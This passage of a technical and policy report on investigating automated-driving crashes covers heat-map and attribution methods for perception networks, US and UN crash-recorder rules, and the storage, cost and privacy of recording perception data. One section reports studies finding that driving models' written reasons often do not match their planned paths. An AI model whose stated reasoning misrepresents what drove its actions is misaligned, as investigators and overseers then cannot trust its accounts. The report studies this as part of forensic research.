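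A more direct approach is to search for the part of the image that restores the detection. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) divides an image into 100 regions and adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that most helps the detector find the target. The test used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With only the selected regions visible, the detector found 41% of the objects it had missed. Regions chosen by D-RISE recovered 27%, and those chosen by Grad-CAM, a coarser gradient method, recovered 16%.

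This is some of the best evidence in favour of heat maps. If hiding the background makes a missed truck detectable, something in the background was probably suppressing its score. But the search tries many combinations and keeps whatever raises the score, so it may sometimes succeed by chance. Investigators should run the same search on empty road and count how often the detector reports a truck there. A mostly hidden picture is also unlike anything a car's camera produces.

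Even a correct heat map shows only which part of an image mattered, not which feature of that part. A bright patch along the top of a trailer could reflect low contrast with the sky, an unusual shape or the absence of a cab. Investigators can therefore use heat maps to choose which counterfactual tests to run first, but they need those tests to identify what in the scene caused the failure.

### Finding the stage inside a detector

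Data from inside the network make it easier to identify the stage at which detection failed. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that traces a missed object through the steps of a detector. It first checks whether any final box covered the object. If one did, it checks whether the box had the right label, another label or no label above the threshold. If none did, it checks whether any of the initial candidate boxes covered the object.

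They applied it to two widely used detectors, which had missed 29% and 33% of the 36,335 objects in a set of COCO images. The misses divided like this:

| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The detector moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier treated the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
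| The classifier took it for another kind of object | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A badly placed box displaced a correct detection | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last row, the duplicate-removal failure that Petsiuk and colleagues gave as an example, is uncommon. Most often the detector had a box in the right place but scored its contents too low.

The pattern was different for images of a person turning objects in front of a robot's camera. There, the detectors mostly mistook the objects for other objects. Miller and colleagues infer that the training set had too few pictures from those angles. This is plausible and resembles the suspicion about the angled fire engine at Culver City, but they did not retrain the detectors to check it.

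No crash investigation described so far located a failure this precisely. An investigator with a faithful replay could draw a box around the truck and run the same checks. The algorithm would need to be adapted for newer detectors that don't start from a grid of boxes, and it doesn't cover tracking or sensor fusion, which come after the detector. It also cannot show why the classifier scored the truck as background.

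### Can anyone trust the maps?

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. A map that explains what a network has learned should then change completely. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. The maps that stayed almost the same resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

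Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Some heat maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture, although the network had learned nothing true about what the picture contained.

Later work complicated these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version on pictures that each combined several objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues tried four map methods on three object detectors. On their scale of sensitivity to the weights, all four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, two scored 5 and two scored 1. The researchers conclude that the detector matters more than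 the map method. Their evidence is weak because they judged the maps partly by eye and on only 15 images, but it is a good reason to test a method on the network involved in the crash instead of relying on its results on other networks.

A heat map can change with the network's weights and still be wrong. A harder test measures the map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and recording how fast the network's score falls. A smaller area under the resulting curve is supposed to mean a better map. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) applied this test to a pedestrian detector, using 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving video.

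The measure depended heavily on how strongly the network had detected the pedestrian, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.82 in the two datasets. A detection score that starts at 0.2 can't leave much area under its curve, however poor the map is. Maps of weak detections therefore look more faithful than they are, and these are the detections crash investigators would be studying. Among detections of similar strength, D-RISE maps were still less faithful on one dataset than on the other, so a method that works on one set of roads may not work as well on another.

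The audit left out pedestrians whom the detector had missed. Of the 6,000 pedestrians in each dataset, the detector had no adequately placed detection for 27% in one and 21% in the other, even with a threshold of only 0.001. Leaving them out was reasonable because the study needed detections to explain, but it means the audit did not test heat maps of complete misses.

The strongest support for D-RISE comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the cause of the errors. Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box and trained a detector on the altered images. When they later moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. This shows that a map can reveal an association learned in training. But a dot is small and easy to highlight, and the experiment concerned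 false detections. Low contrast between a whole trailer and the sky would be harder to reveal this way.

### Activations and training examples

A network's intermediate values, called activations, sometimes contain traces of an object missing from the output. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) reports that when a traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its activations usually still had active regions, some of them at the sign's position. A second program can learn to recognise such traces. *LFA* (2026) describes a monitor trained to flag any image in which a detector has missed at least one labelled object. Such monitors could warn that a detector missed something, but not explain why.

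Engineers can look for a reason by searching the activations for a concept, such as visible wheels. They run the network on many images of vehicles with and without visible wheels, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and find the direction $v$ that best separates the two groups. They can then measure how far the crash image's activations lie along that direction.

This measurement alone shows only that the information is present, because later layers may ignore it. So engineers also change the activations and run the remaining layers:

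$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose adding the wheel direction raises the trailer's score from 0.31 to 0.66, while random directions of the same length leave it near 0.31. That would be good evidence that the missing wheels mattered to this network, and nobody would need to paint wheels onto the image to get it.

But vehicles with visible wheels also tend to have dark gaps underneath them, and the direction may represent both. If $\alpha$ is large, the altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces. Engineers would need to check the result against photographs of similar trailers with and without visible wheels.

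Other methods trace an output back to training examples. One family, called influence functions, estimates how the network's error on the crash image would change if a training picture had counted slightly more:

$$\text{change in error} \approx -\,\nabla L_{\text{crash}}^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

Each $\nabla L$ is the direction in which moving the weights increases the error on that picture fastest, and $H$ describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. For a network with 50 million weights, $H$ has 2.5 quadrillion entries, so software has to approximate it.

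These methods address the question about training. They could, for example, find a training picture in which a labeller forgot to mark a crossing trailer, so that the network learned to treat it as background. They are much less useful if the training set contained too few such trailers, because they can only rank the pictures in it. They also require the training set itself, which an investigator may not get even if the manufacturer hands over the weights.

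### Networks without an object list

An end-to-end driving network may have no score for a trailer at any stage, but engineers can train it to produce a list of objects as an extra output. In a simple version, the network first computes shared features, and two separate branches use them:

$$h = \phi(x), \qquad \text{path} = g(h), \qquad \text{objects} = d(h)$$

An engineer could delete the object branch $d$ without changing how the car drives. If the log lists a trailer, the shared features contained enough information to detect it, but the path branch may not have used that information. If the log lists no trailer, the path branch may still have responded to it. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the planner receives the object list or only shares features with it.

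Heat maps still work on an end-to-end planner if the target is the planned path. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) treats six camera views as one image and searches for the parts needed to keep the path close to the original. It tested three planners on the public driving dataset nuScenes and measured how heavily each plan relied on a few areas or cameras. These measures correlated with path errors and helped predict collision risk. The method is too slow to run while driving, but that wouldn't matter after a crash.

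A heat map can be computed for the path instead of the missing detection, because the network always outputs a path. But if the car drove straight at a trailer, the map may highlight the lane markings and not the trailer. The network may have failed to register the trailer, or it may have registered it but not used it to choose the path.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some driving models now produce a sentence of explanation before they output a path. The hope that such explanations could help crash investigators predates these models. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", in which a driverless car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. An explanation that included what the car had observed would give investigators clues.

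*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model of this kind from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its training data pairs driving decisions with their causes, using labels produced partly by software and partly by people. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs, to make the model's written reasoning consistent with its driving.

Investigators need more than consistency between the written reasoning and the car's action. Suppose a car stops at a red light where a pedestrian is also waiting, and its written reasoning is "stopping for the pedestrian". The text matches the action, but the car may have stopped only because of the light. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between reasoning that improves performance and "faithful" reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision.

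Alpamayo's design allows its written reasons to differ from the actual basis for its planned path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a language model first processes the camera images, the car's recent movement and a prompt, then writes its reasons. A second network turns random noise into a path step by step. At every layer, this network has access to the language model's stored values for the whole sequence, including the images. It can therefore use the written reasons, but it can also plan from the images and recent movement without relying much on the text.

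In tests, models often planned paths that did not match their written reasoning. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand unusual driving scenarios, such as road closures and accidents, and used software to compare the steering and acceleration described in the text with the planned path. Alpamayo 2 planned better paths than the other models tested, but its text fully matched its path in only 14% of scenarios. The most consistent model reached 50%. This measure is strict because a single mismatch makes the whole scenario count as inconsistent. Averaged over individual actions, Alpamayo 2 scored 0.56 out of 1.

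Other researchers changed the text to see whether the path followed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. For example, they changed a sentence about nudging left around a stopped truck into one about nudging right. Because any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

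$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the new path and the original one. Changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a comparatively small shift could still matter next to a parked truck.

They also erased objects that the models had named as reasons and ran the models again. They conclude from both tests that the text is only weakly tied to the driving. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA describes, so the result is not a fair test of NVIDIA's claim about that model. But changing the text had a weak effect across the models, including Alpamayo-1.5, which had received reinforcement learning.

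*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result with more extreme instructions and calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative". The model produced nearly identical paths whether the text called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, as long as it still had either the images or the car's recent movement.

The case for written reasoning is stronger than these results suggest. When text and path disagreed, Wagner and colleagues found that the text was usually right. Suppose a model outputs text saying the car should brake for a stopped truck, but the car hits it. The text doesn't explain the path, but it is evidence that part of the model had detected the truck. Like the recovered detections from Key Largo, it would lead investigators to look for the failure at a later stage. Training can also improve faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues raised it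 by 4% over one training method and 18% over another, and their model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes.

The text is least useful when it doesn't mention the object. One example from Manalu and colleagues is "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." After a crash into a trailer, an investigator would learn little more from that sentence than from the "No vehicle" entry in the Mach-E's log.

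### What would make a method usable as evidence

Investigators don't need certainty, because finding a probable cause is different from proving a criminal case (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*). But investigators need to know how often a method is wrong, and the best way to find out is to test it on failures whose cause is known. ACAV, the tool for explaining simulated crashes, was tested this way with planted software faults.

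For perception, engineers could train several versions of the crashed car's network, leaving pictures of trailers without visible wheels out of some of them. Analysts who don't know which version is which would then apply the method to each version's misses. Suppose it blames missing wheels in 80% of the misses that the gap in training caused, and in 20% of the others. If both kinds of miss were equally likely beforehand, a result that blames the wheels is right with probability

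$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

If the method also blames the wheels in 60% of the other misses, the probability falls to 57%, hardly better than a coin toss.

The test should use complete misses as well as weak detections, in similar light and on similar roads to the crash. Analysts should also fix the target box, the layer and the other settings in advance, because someone who tries enough settings will eventually get a map that supports a favoured theory. After that, each method needs a check on the crash itself:

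| Method | Question it can help answer | Check on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map for a chosen target | Which feature of the scene mattered, but only its location | Changing the marked area changes the score more than changing other areas of the same size |
| Tracing candidate boxes | At which stage the detector lost the object | The replay reproduces what the car logged, and correcting the failed step restores the detection |
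| Altering a concept in the activations | Which feature of the scene mattered | The concept restores the detection, random directions don't, and real photographs agree |
| Tracing to training examples | Why training left the network sensitive | Networks retrained without the named pictures score the object differently |
| Written reasoning | What the system output, and sometimes at which stage it failed | Changing the stated reason changes the path more than a paraphrase does, and removing the named object changes both |

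## Rules and proposals for recording more of what the system perceived

Replays, heat maps and tests on a network's activations all need data that most cars overwrite within moments. Regulators could require manufacturers to keep it, but current American and UN rules mostly cover how the car moved or whether a person or a computer was driving. The stronger American rules that the NTSB has recommended would require little more data about perception.

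### Twenty seconds of speed and braking

The US rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, sets minimum requirements for the recorders but does not oblige carmakers to install them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, says over 99% of vehicles have one.

The extension from 5 seconds at 2 Hz to 20 seconds at 10 Hz began with a 2015 law in which Congress told NHTSA to study how many seconds of data are needed to explain a crash. The agency found that five seconds captured less than 1% of the total time of events at intersections. Twenty seconds should capture up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including rolling through a stop or running a red light. The higher sampling rate helps capture events that last less than half a second, such as anti-lock braking or pressing the wrong pedal.

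The longer recording will reach new cars gradually. The requirement NHTSA issued in December 2024 was to cover every new car with an EDR from September 2027. Carmakers petitioned, and in May 2026 the agency delayed the start by a year and phased the requirement in over four years. A quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars must comply in the year from September 2028, half the next year, three-quarters the year after, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

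The extension changes how long and how often the recorder takes its readings, but adds no data about what the car's sensors detect. At Culver City, a 20-second recording would have shown the Tesla accelerating from 21 to 31 mph in the last three seconds. An investigator could have guessed from this that the cruise control no longer had a vehicle to follow, but the recording would not have shown the fire engine.

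### What NTSB asked for

After the Williston crash, NTSB wrote that the 15 data items in Part 563 could not answer even "the simplest questions of who/what controlled an automated vehicle". It made three recommendations about data in 2017:

- H-17-37 asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand automated control systems involved in a crash.
- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and to make the data readily available to at least NTSB and NHTSA.
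- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format, and to make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with such systems on.

The opening words of H-17-37 are broad enough to cover a list of detected objects, but the only data it explicitly calls for are the vehicle's control status and the "frequency and duration of control actions", meaning whether the system was steering or braking, how often and for how long. A recorder could have captured all of that at Williston without recording anything about the truck. In the same passage, NTSB quotes a 2016 NHTSA policy that called for recorders to show how a vehicle "sensed and responded to its driving environment". The word "sensed" refers to perception more directly than anything in the three recommendations.

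In its February 2018 reply, NHTSA left industry to define which data cars should record. Within days of the Williston report, it had asked SAE International for help with a standard, and the two had met once. Until the industry agreed on a list, NHTSA preferred voluntary guidance, which encouraged developers to collect crash data and be able to share it with the authorities. The guidance focused on Level 3 and above, although parts of it could apply to a Level 2 car like the one at Williston. NHTSA confirmed that manufacturers were not required to make cars record the use of driving automation at any level. It asked the board to rate its response to all three recommendations as acceptable.

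The board eventually did the opposite, marking all three "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded" in letters sent in April (NTSB, 2026). An undated NHTSA list still shows them as open, but it includes none of the board's 2026 recommendations, so it probably predates the letters. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page about its automated-vehicle cases, states that no requirement exists to record any parameter of how partial or advanced automation operated.

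A new recommendation, H-26-3, replaces them. Under it, NHTSA would amend Part 563 so that new cars capable of Level 2 driving record at least four things: whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or refused to engage, what alerts it gave the driver, and faults in functions such as AEB, FCW and lane centring. This is more practical than the 2017 wording because it specifies the rule to change and the items to add. It still doesn't mention detections, scores or images, although the phrase "at a minimum" allows NHTSA to include them.

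If NHTSA adopted H-26-3 as written, the rule would require less data about the road ahead than the Philadelphia Mach-E already recorded. That car's BlueCruise module stored the distance to the vehicle ahead and a few small images, neither of which H-26-3 lists. The rule would help in cases like San Antonio, where the BlueCruise module recorded nothing, because the airbag module would also have stored the driving system's status. NTSB argues that without a federal requirement, data on partial automation remain inconsistent and out of reach for police, investigators and even carmakers. A common minimum would help with that problem, but it wouldn't do much to explain why a camera missed a car.

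NHTSA's final rule on EDRs came out five weeks after the board's letters and dealt only with the timetable.

### Flags that separate human from machine

Cars at Level 3 and above raise the legal question of whether the person or the computer was responsible at the moment of a crash, and EDR data may not be enough to answer it. Engineers have designed a separate recorder for this purpose, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to NHTSA, an EDR records a series of measurements over time, while a DSSAD records timestamped "flags" that distinguish human from machine operation.

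UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It records events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre, and each entry must be traceable to the software version that was running. China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, has been in force since January 2026. Both apply only to automated driving in the strict sense, so neither would have covered any of the Tesla or Ford crashes described so far.

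The engineering body IEEE published a DSSAD standard, IEEE 1616.1, in 2023, also for Levels 3 to 5. An IEEE group asked NHTSA to write it into Part 563, calling the recorder a "Scientific Witness" and claiming that 60 other countries already used such solutions. NHTSA declined because that would require a new rulemaking. It said it was taking part in UN work on a global regulation for automated driving, which may include a DSSAD. If the United States votes for such a regulation, NHTSA must begin a process to consider it but is not committed to adopting it.

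| Rule or recommendation | Control status | Detected objects | Images | Software version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR rule, Part 563 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| UN Regulation 157 | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| NTSB's H-17-37 (2017) | Requested | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| NTSB's H-26-3 (2026) | Requested | Not named | Not named | Not named |

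Flags are designed to show whether the system or a person was driving. In Tempe, they would have shown that Uber's system was driving and that the operator had not taken over, and they might have marked the emergency. They would not have recorded the system's changing labels for the pedestrian, which explain why the software failed to predict her path.

The software version is the most useful entry in the table for anyone who hopes to replay a crash. It takes up a few bytes, and without it nobody can be sure of running the right network. But it helps only if the manufacturer can still produce that version. A rule could also require the car to store a fingerprint of its weights and settings, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. Investigators could then recompute the code from the manufacturer's archived copy and confirm that it was the version in the car.

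### Four kinds of richer record

Some proposals would record much more than flags. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka suggested that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status. The idea suits crash investigation, but its usefulness depends largely on what counts as relevant. For a perception network, internal status could mean a single confidence score or the millions of values that pass between its layers.

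The options below are arranged by what each would let an investigator find out. The sizes are for 30 seconds of driving.

| What the car keeps | Approximate size | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: objects, tracks, planned path, alerts | 9 MB | What the system output |
| Scores and rejected candidates, with each sensor's reports before fusion | 170 MB | At which stage it lost the object |
| Raw images, with calibration, software version and the network's memory | 16 GB | Which feature of the scene made the difference, through counterfactual tests |
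| Selected activations, once a second | 1.2 GB | No question by itself, but a strict check on a replay |

Uber's log contained roughly the system's outputs. Tesla's snapshot from Key Largo contained outputs and five seconds of video. The Mach-E's log contained less, covering only the vehicle ahead in the car's own lane.

A record of scores and rejected candidates would have settled much of the uncertainty about the Delray Beach crash, though it would not have shown why any score was low. It would have shown whether the truck scored just under the threshold or far below it, whether the tracking software discarded good detections, and what the radar detected before fusion.

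That requires a counterfactual test on the raw images. Anyone who has the images, the matching software and the network's memory can in principle also regenerate the two smaller records, the scores and the outputs. Those are still worth storing separately, because they make it possible to check that the replay is faithful, and they remain readable if the manufacturer goes out of business or can no longer run the old software.

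A good replay reproduces the network's activations, so a car that keeps its raw images has little reason to keep every activation too. A sample of activations taken once a second would show whether the replay differed from the original run in the car, and in which layer the difference began. A fingerprint of each layer's values would be far smaller, but it could only confirm an exact match. Two chips that round numbers slightly differently would produce different fingerprints even if every score agreed to three decimal places.

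For an end-to-end driving network, the smaller records may contain only the planned path and the commands. In that case, an investigator can learn more only from the raw images.

### The storage sum

The figure for raw images assumes eight cameras of 1280 by 960 pixels, with 12 bits for each pixel and 36 images a second. Twelve bits are 1.5 bytes, so the data rate is

$$8 \times 1280 \times 960 \times 1.5 \times 36 \approx 531\ \text{million bytes per second}$$

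or 531 MB a second. Thirty seconds come to about 16 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory card, although such a card could not accept data that fast.

The other sizes depend on further assumptions, so only their order of magnitude matters. The size of the outputs assumes that the software tracks 100 objects and stores 20 four-byte numbers for each, 36 times a second. The size of the scores assumes that the network produces 1,000 candidates per image and the car keeps ten two-byte numbers for each. The size of the activations assumes that the car saves one layer, with 160 by 120 positions and 256 one-byte values at each position, once a second for all eight cameras. Saving that layer for every image would take 42 GB, more than the images themselves.

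Alhabib and Yadav (2024), in *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate that an autonomous vehicle's cameras produce 20 to 40 MB a second and its lidar 10 to 70 MB. The camera estimate is between a thirteenth and a twenty-seventh of the raw rate calculated above, which suggests fewer or smaller cameras, or compressed video. At that rate, 30 seconds of camera data would take about 1 GB. Ordinary compression discards detail, so a rule written in terms of "video" might produce recordings that look fine to a jury but are of little use for a replay. Lossless compression would save less space. If it halved the raw size, the 30 seconds would need 8 GB.

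Carmakers could also record less. The last ten seconds of uncompressed video from three forward cameras would take up 2 GB. That would be enough for a network that processes each camera separately, but a network that combines all eight views would be missing part of its input. Halving the frame rate is risky because a network with a memory would then receive a different sequence from the one it processed on the road.

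Outputs and scores together take about 1% of the space that raw images do, so data volume is a weak objection to recording them. A regulator could start by requiring these records.

### What it would cost

NHTSA estimated that the longer EDR recording would cost between $0.87 a car, where new software is enough, and $2.20, where the car also needs new hardware. Suppliers still objected that the extra data takes longer to write and may need larger capacitors to supply power in a crash, which can change the circuit board, its housing and the space it takes up in the car. They might then have to repeat crash tests, and software has to be finished 18 months before production. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory.

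Neither estimate is much use for images. A two-byte speed reading, taken ten times a second for 20 seconds, fills 400 bytes, and 16 GB is about 40 million times as much. However, a small airbag controller stores a car's speed, whereas a computer that runs a perception network already handles every image. The extra cost is mainly for memory to hold 30 seconds of images and a safe place to store them afterwards.

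The benefit is also hard to quantify. NHTSA couldn't estimate how many lives the longer EDR recording would save, because better data saves lives only through later changes to cars and rules. Any proposal to record perception would have the same problem. It would also need people who can use the data, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues already warn of a possible shortage of investigators and a lack of training in these systems.

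Part 563 applies only to cars that have a recorder. The carmakers' association told NHTSA that, where a redesign wasn't feasible in time, manufacturers might switch off the EDR until it was. NHTSA gave this risk as a reason for the delay. Adding an expensive requirement for perception data to the same rule could therefore leave investigators with less data than they have now. It would be better to attach the requirement to the driving system, so that manufacturers could sell hands-free steering only in cars that keep the required record. Few manufacturers would drop a feature that customers pay for just to avoid adding memory.

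Fitting the full recorder to only one car in 20 would cut the cost further. This could work for fleet investigations, where a sample of crashes in glare may be enough to find a pattern. But if one of the other 19 cars killed someone, the family would have no full recording of what the system perceived.

### Surviving the crash

Copying 16 GB out of temporary memory takes 16 seconds at 1 GB a second, but the impact may cut the power immediately. A power loss may be how the San Antonio car lost its BlueCruise record, which would have been much smaller than 16 GB.

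Writing everything to permanent storage as the car drives would avoid the problem but wear out the storage. At 531 MB a second, a car writes 1.9 terabytes an hour. A drive rated for 600 terabytes of total writes would reach that limit after about 314 hours, less than a year for someone who drives an hour a day.

The car could instead start copying at the first sign of trouble, such as a collision warning, hard braking or a sudden pull on the steering wheel. Then most of the recording would be safe by the time of impact. But this would not help in the crashes for which investigators most need the images, such as the two Florida trailer crashes. In both, there was no warning and nobody braked, so the copying would have begun only when the car hit the trailer.

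Some reserve power is therefore necessary. A storage drive that draws 10 watts needs 160 joules to run for 16 seconds. A small bank of capacitors can hold that much, but the memory and processor need power too. Copying the most important data first can reduce the risk. At that speed, the software version, outputs and scores take well under a second to copy, and the last ten seconds from the forward cameras take another two seconds. The rest can follow for as long as the power lasts.

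### Impacts too soft to trigger a recorder

Under Part 563, a recorder has to save its data when an airbag or a similar one-use restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds. A collision with a pedestrian may do neither. If a car of mass $M$ hits a person of mass $m$ at speed $v$ and carries the person along, it slows by

$$\Delta v = v\,\frac{m}{M+m}$$

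A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 39 mph, the speed in the Tempe crash, slows by about 1.4 mph from the impact. The car would have to be traveling at almost 140 mph for the impact alone to reach the threshold.

A perception recorder could use a more sensitive trigger, but the trigger shouldn't depend on the perception system. If the network never detected the pedestrian, software that saves data only when it predicts a collision will not save anything. Bumper sensors, a microphone or the driver's braking after the impact would work independently of the cameras, as would a button if the driver is willing to press it.

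Saving recordings when nothing was hit may also be worthwhile. A recorder that saved images whenever a driver overrode the steering could have captured the two earlier swerves at Mountain View, and a few recordings chosen at random might have supplied safe passes for comparison. Random recordings would also help estimate how often cars meet the conditions in the glare investigation without crashing, a figure the investigation lacked.

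Ten overrides a day at 16 GB each would produce 160 GB, so the car would have to save only outputs and scores for most overrides, or delete the images after a few days unless someone asked for them.

When data is deleted on a schedule, the record of a crash survives only if someone learns of the crash in time to stop the deletion. The NTSB found that Ford's data service did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers could be slow to learn of crashes involving partial automation. Its recommendation H-26-2 asks NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars have equipment that notifies the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. The recommendation is meant to improve crash statistics, but the notification could also be used to stop the car or the company from deleting the data.

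### Trade secrets

Manufacturers have good reason to worry about handing over scores and activations. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an outsider can copy a network by observing its inputs and outputs. The record of a single crash would probably not help a competitor much, since consecutive images over 30 seconds look very much alike, but a public archive of thousands of such records might.

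Raw images are less likely to expose the manufacturer's secrets. They show a public road and reveal the camera's quality but nothing about the network's weights. The risk is greater when investigators want to replay the images, because someone then has to run the manufacturer's software.

For security audits, Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend giving a trustworthy, independent third party full access to the network, provided it keeps what it learns confidential. A crash laboratory could work the same way, publishing the result of a counterfactual test but not the network's weights. If a manufacturer refused even this, it could run the tests on its own computers while investigators chose the changes and watched. The manufacturer could not easily substitute a different network unnoticed, because the substitute would have to reproduce every score recorded during the original approach.

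Such arrangements would change the situation NTSB described after the Williston crash, when it concluded that nobody could analyse or verify this kind of data without the manufacturer's involvement. The manufacturer would still be involved, but outsiders could detect its errors.

### Privacy

An EDR is relatively easy to defend on privacy grounds. NHTSA notes that Part 563 doesn't require any data that identifies a person, and that the recorder keeps overwriting its temporary memory unless an event triggers a recording. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may retrieve them only under listed exceptions, including one for traffic safety research that doesn't disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number.

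Recording camera images is harder to defend because most of the people in them do not own the car. Giving the owner sole ownership of the recording does not protect passers-by, and it lets a driver who was at fault withhold the evidence. A driver who was not at fault may be unable to use the recording if only the manufacturer can read the file.

Blurring faces and number plates, the usual way to protect privacy, would damage the evidence because it changes the pixels that the network processed. In a crash with a pedestrian, it could change the image of the pedestrian, the object under investigation. The car would have to keep an encrypted original, with a blurred copy for everyone who doesn't need to run the network.

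The IEEE group that wrote to NHTSA proposes using digital keys to control access to the data. Its standard includes a "forensic gate", which prevents tampering through the car's diagnostic port but allows access for the owner and anyone with a legal exception. This would protect the data from a thief or a careless repair shop. The proposal does not settle who should hold the key to images of other people, which a regulator would have to decide before requiring 30 seconds of video from every crash.

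The short recording period helps protect privacy. A car that holds only the last 30 seconds, and saves them only after a collision, keeps far less footage than a dashcam does. Triggers such as overrides and random samples would be the most useful to investigators, but they would weaken this protection by saving images of people who were not involved in any crash.

### Keeping the training data

The question about training can't be answered from any of these records, so a rule meant to address it would have to apply to the manufacturer's archive instead of the car. The company would need to keep the images, labels and training code used to produce each version it released.

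According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping for high-risk AI systems, but leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to separate acts. Those acts could require carmakers to keep training sets for a set period and in a set form.

The retention period would have to be long, since the Key Largo jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, when the car's software was many versions out of date. Privacy law may require companies to delete pictures on request, which would make exact retraining impossible, although a few missing pictures among millions would seldom matter. The bigger expense is probably keeping old software and computers working so that someone can still train a network the way the company did at the time.
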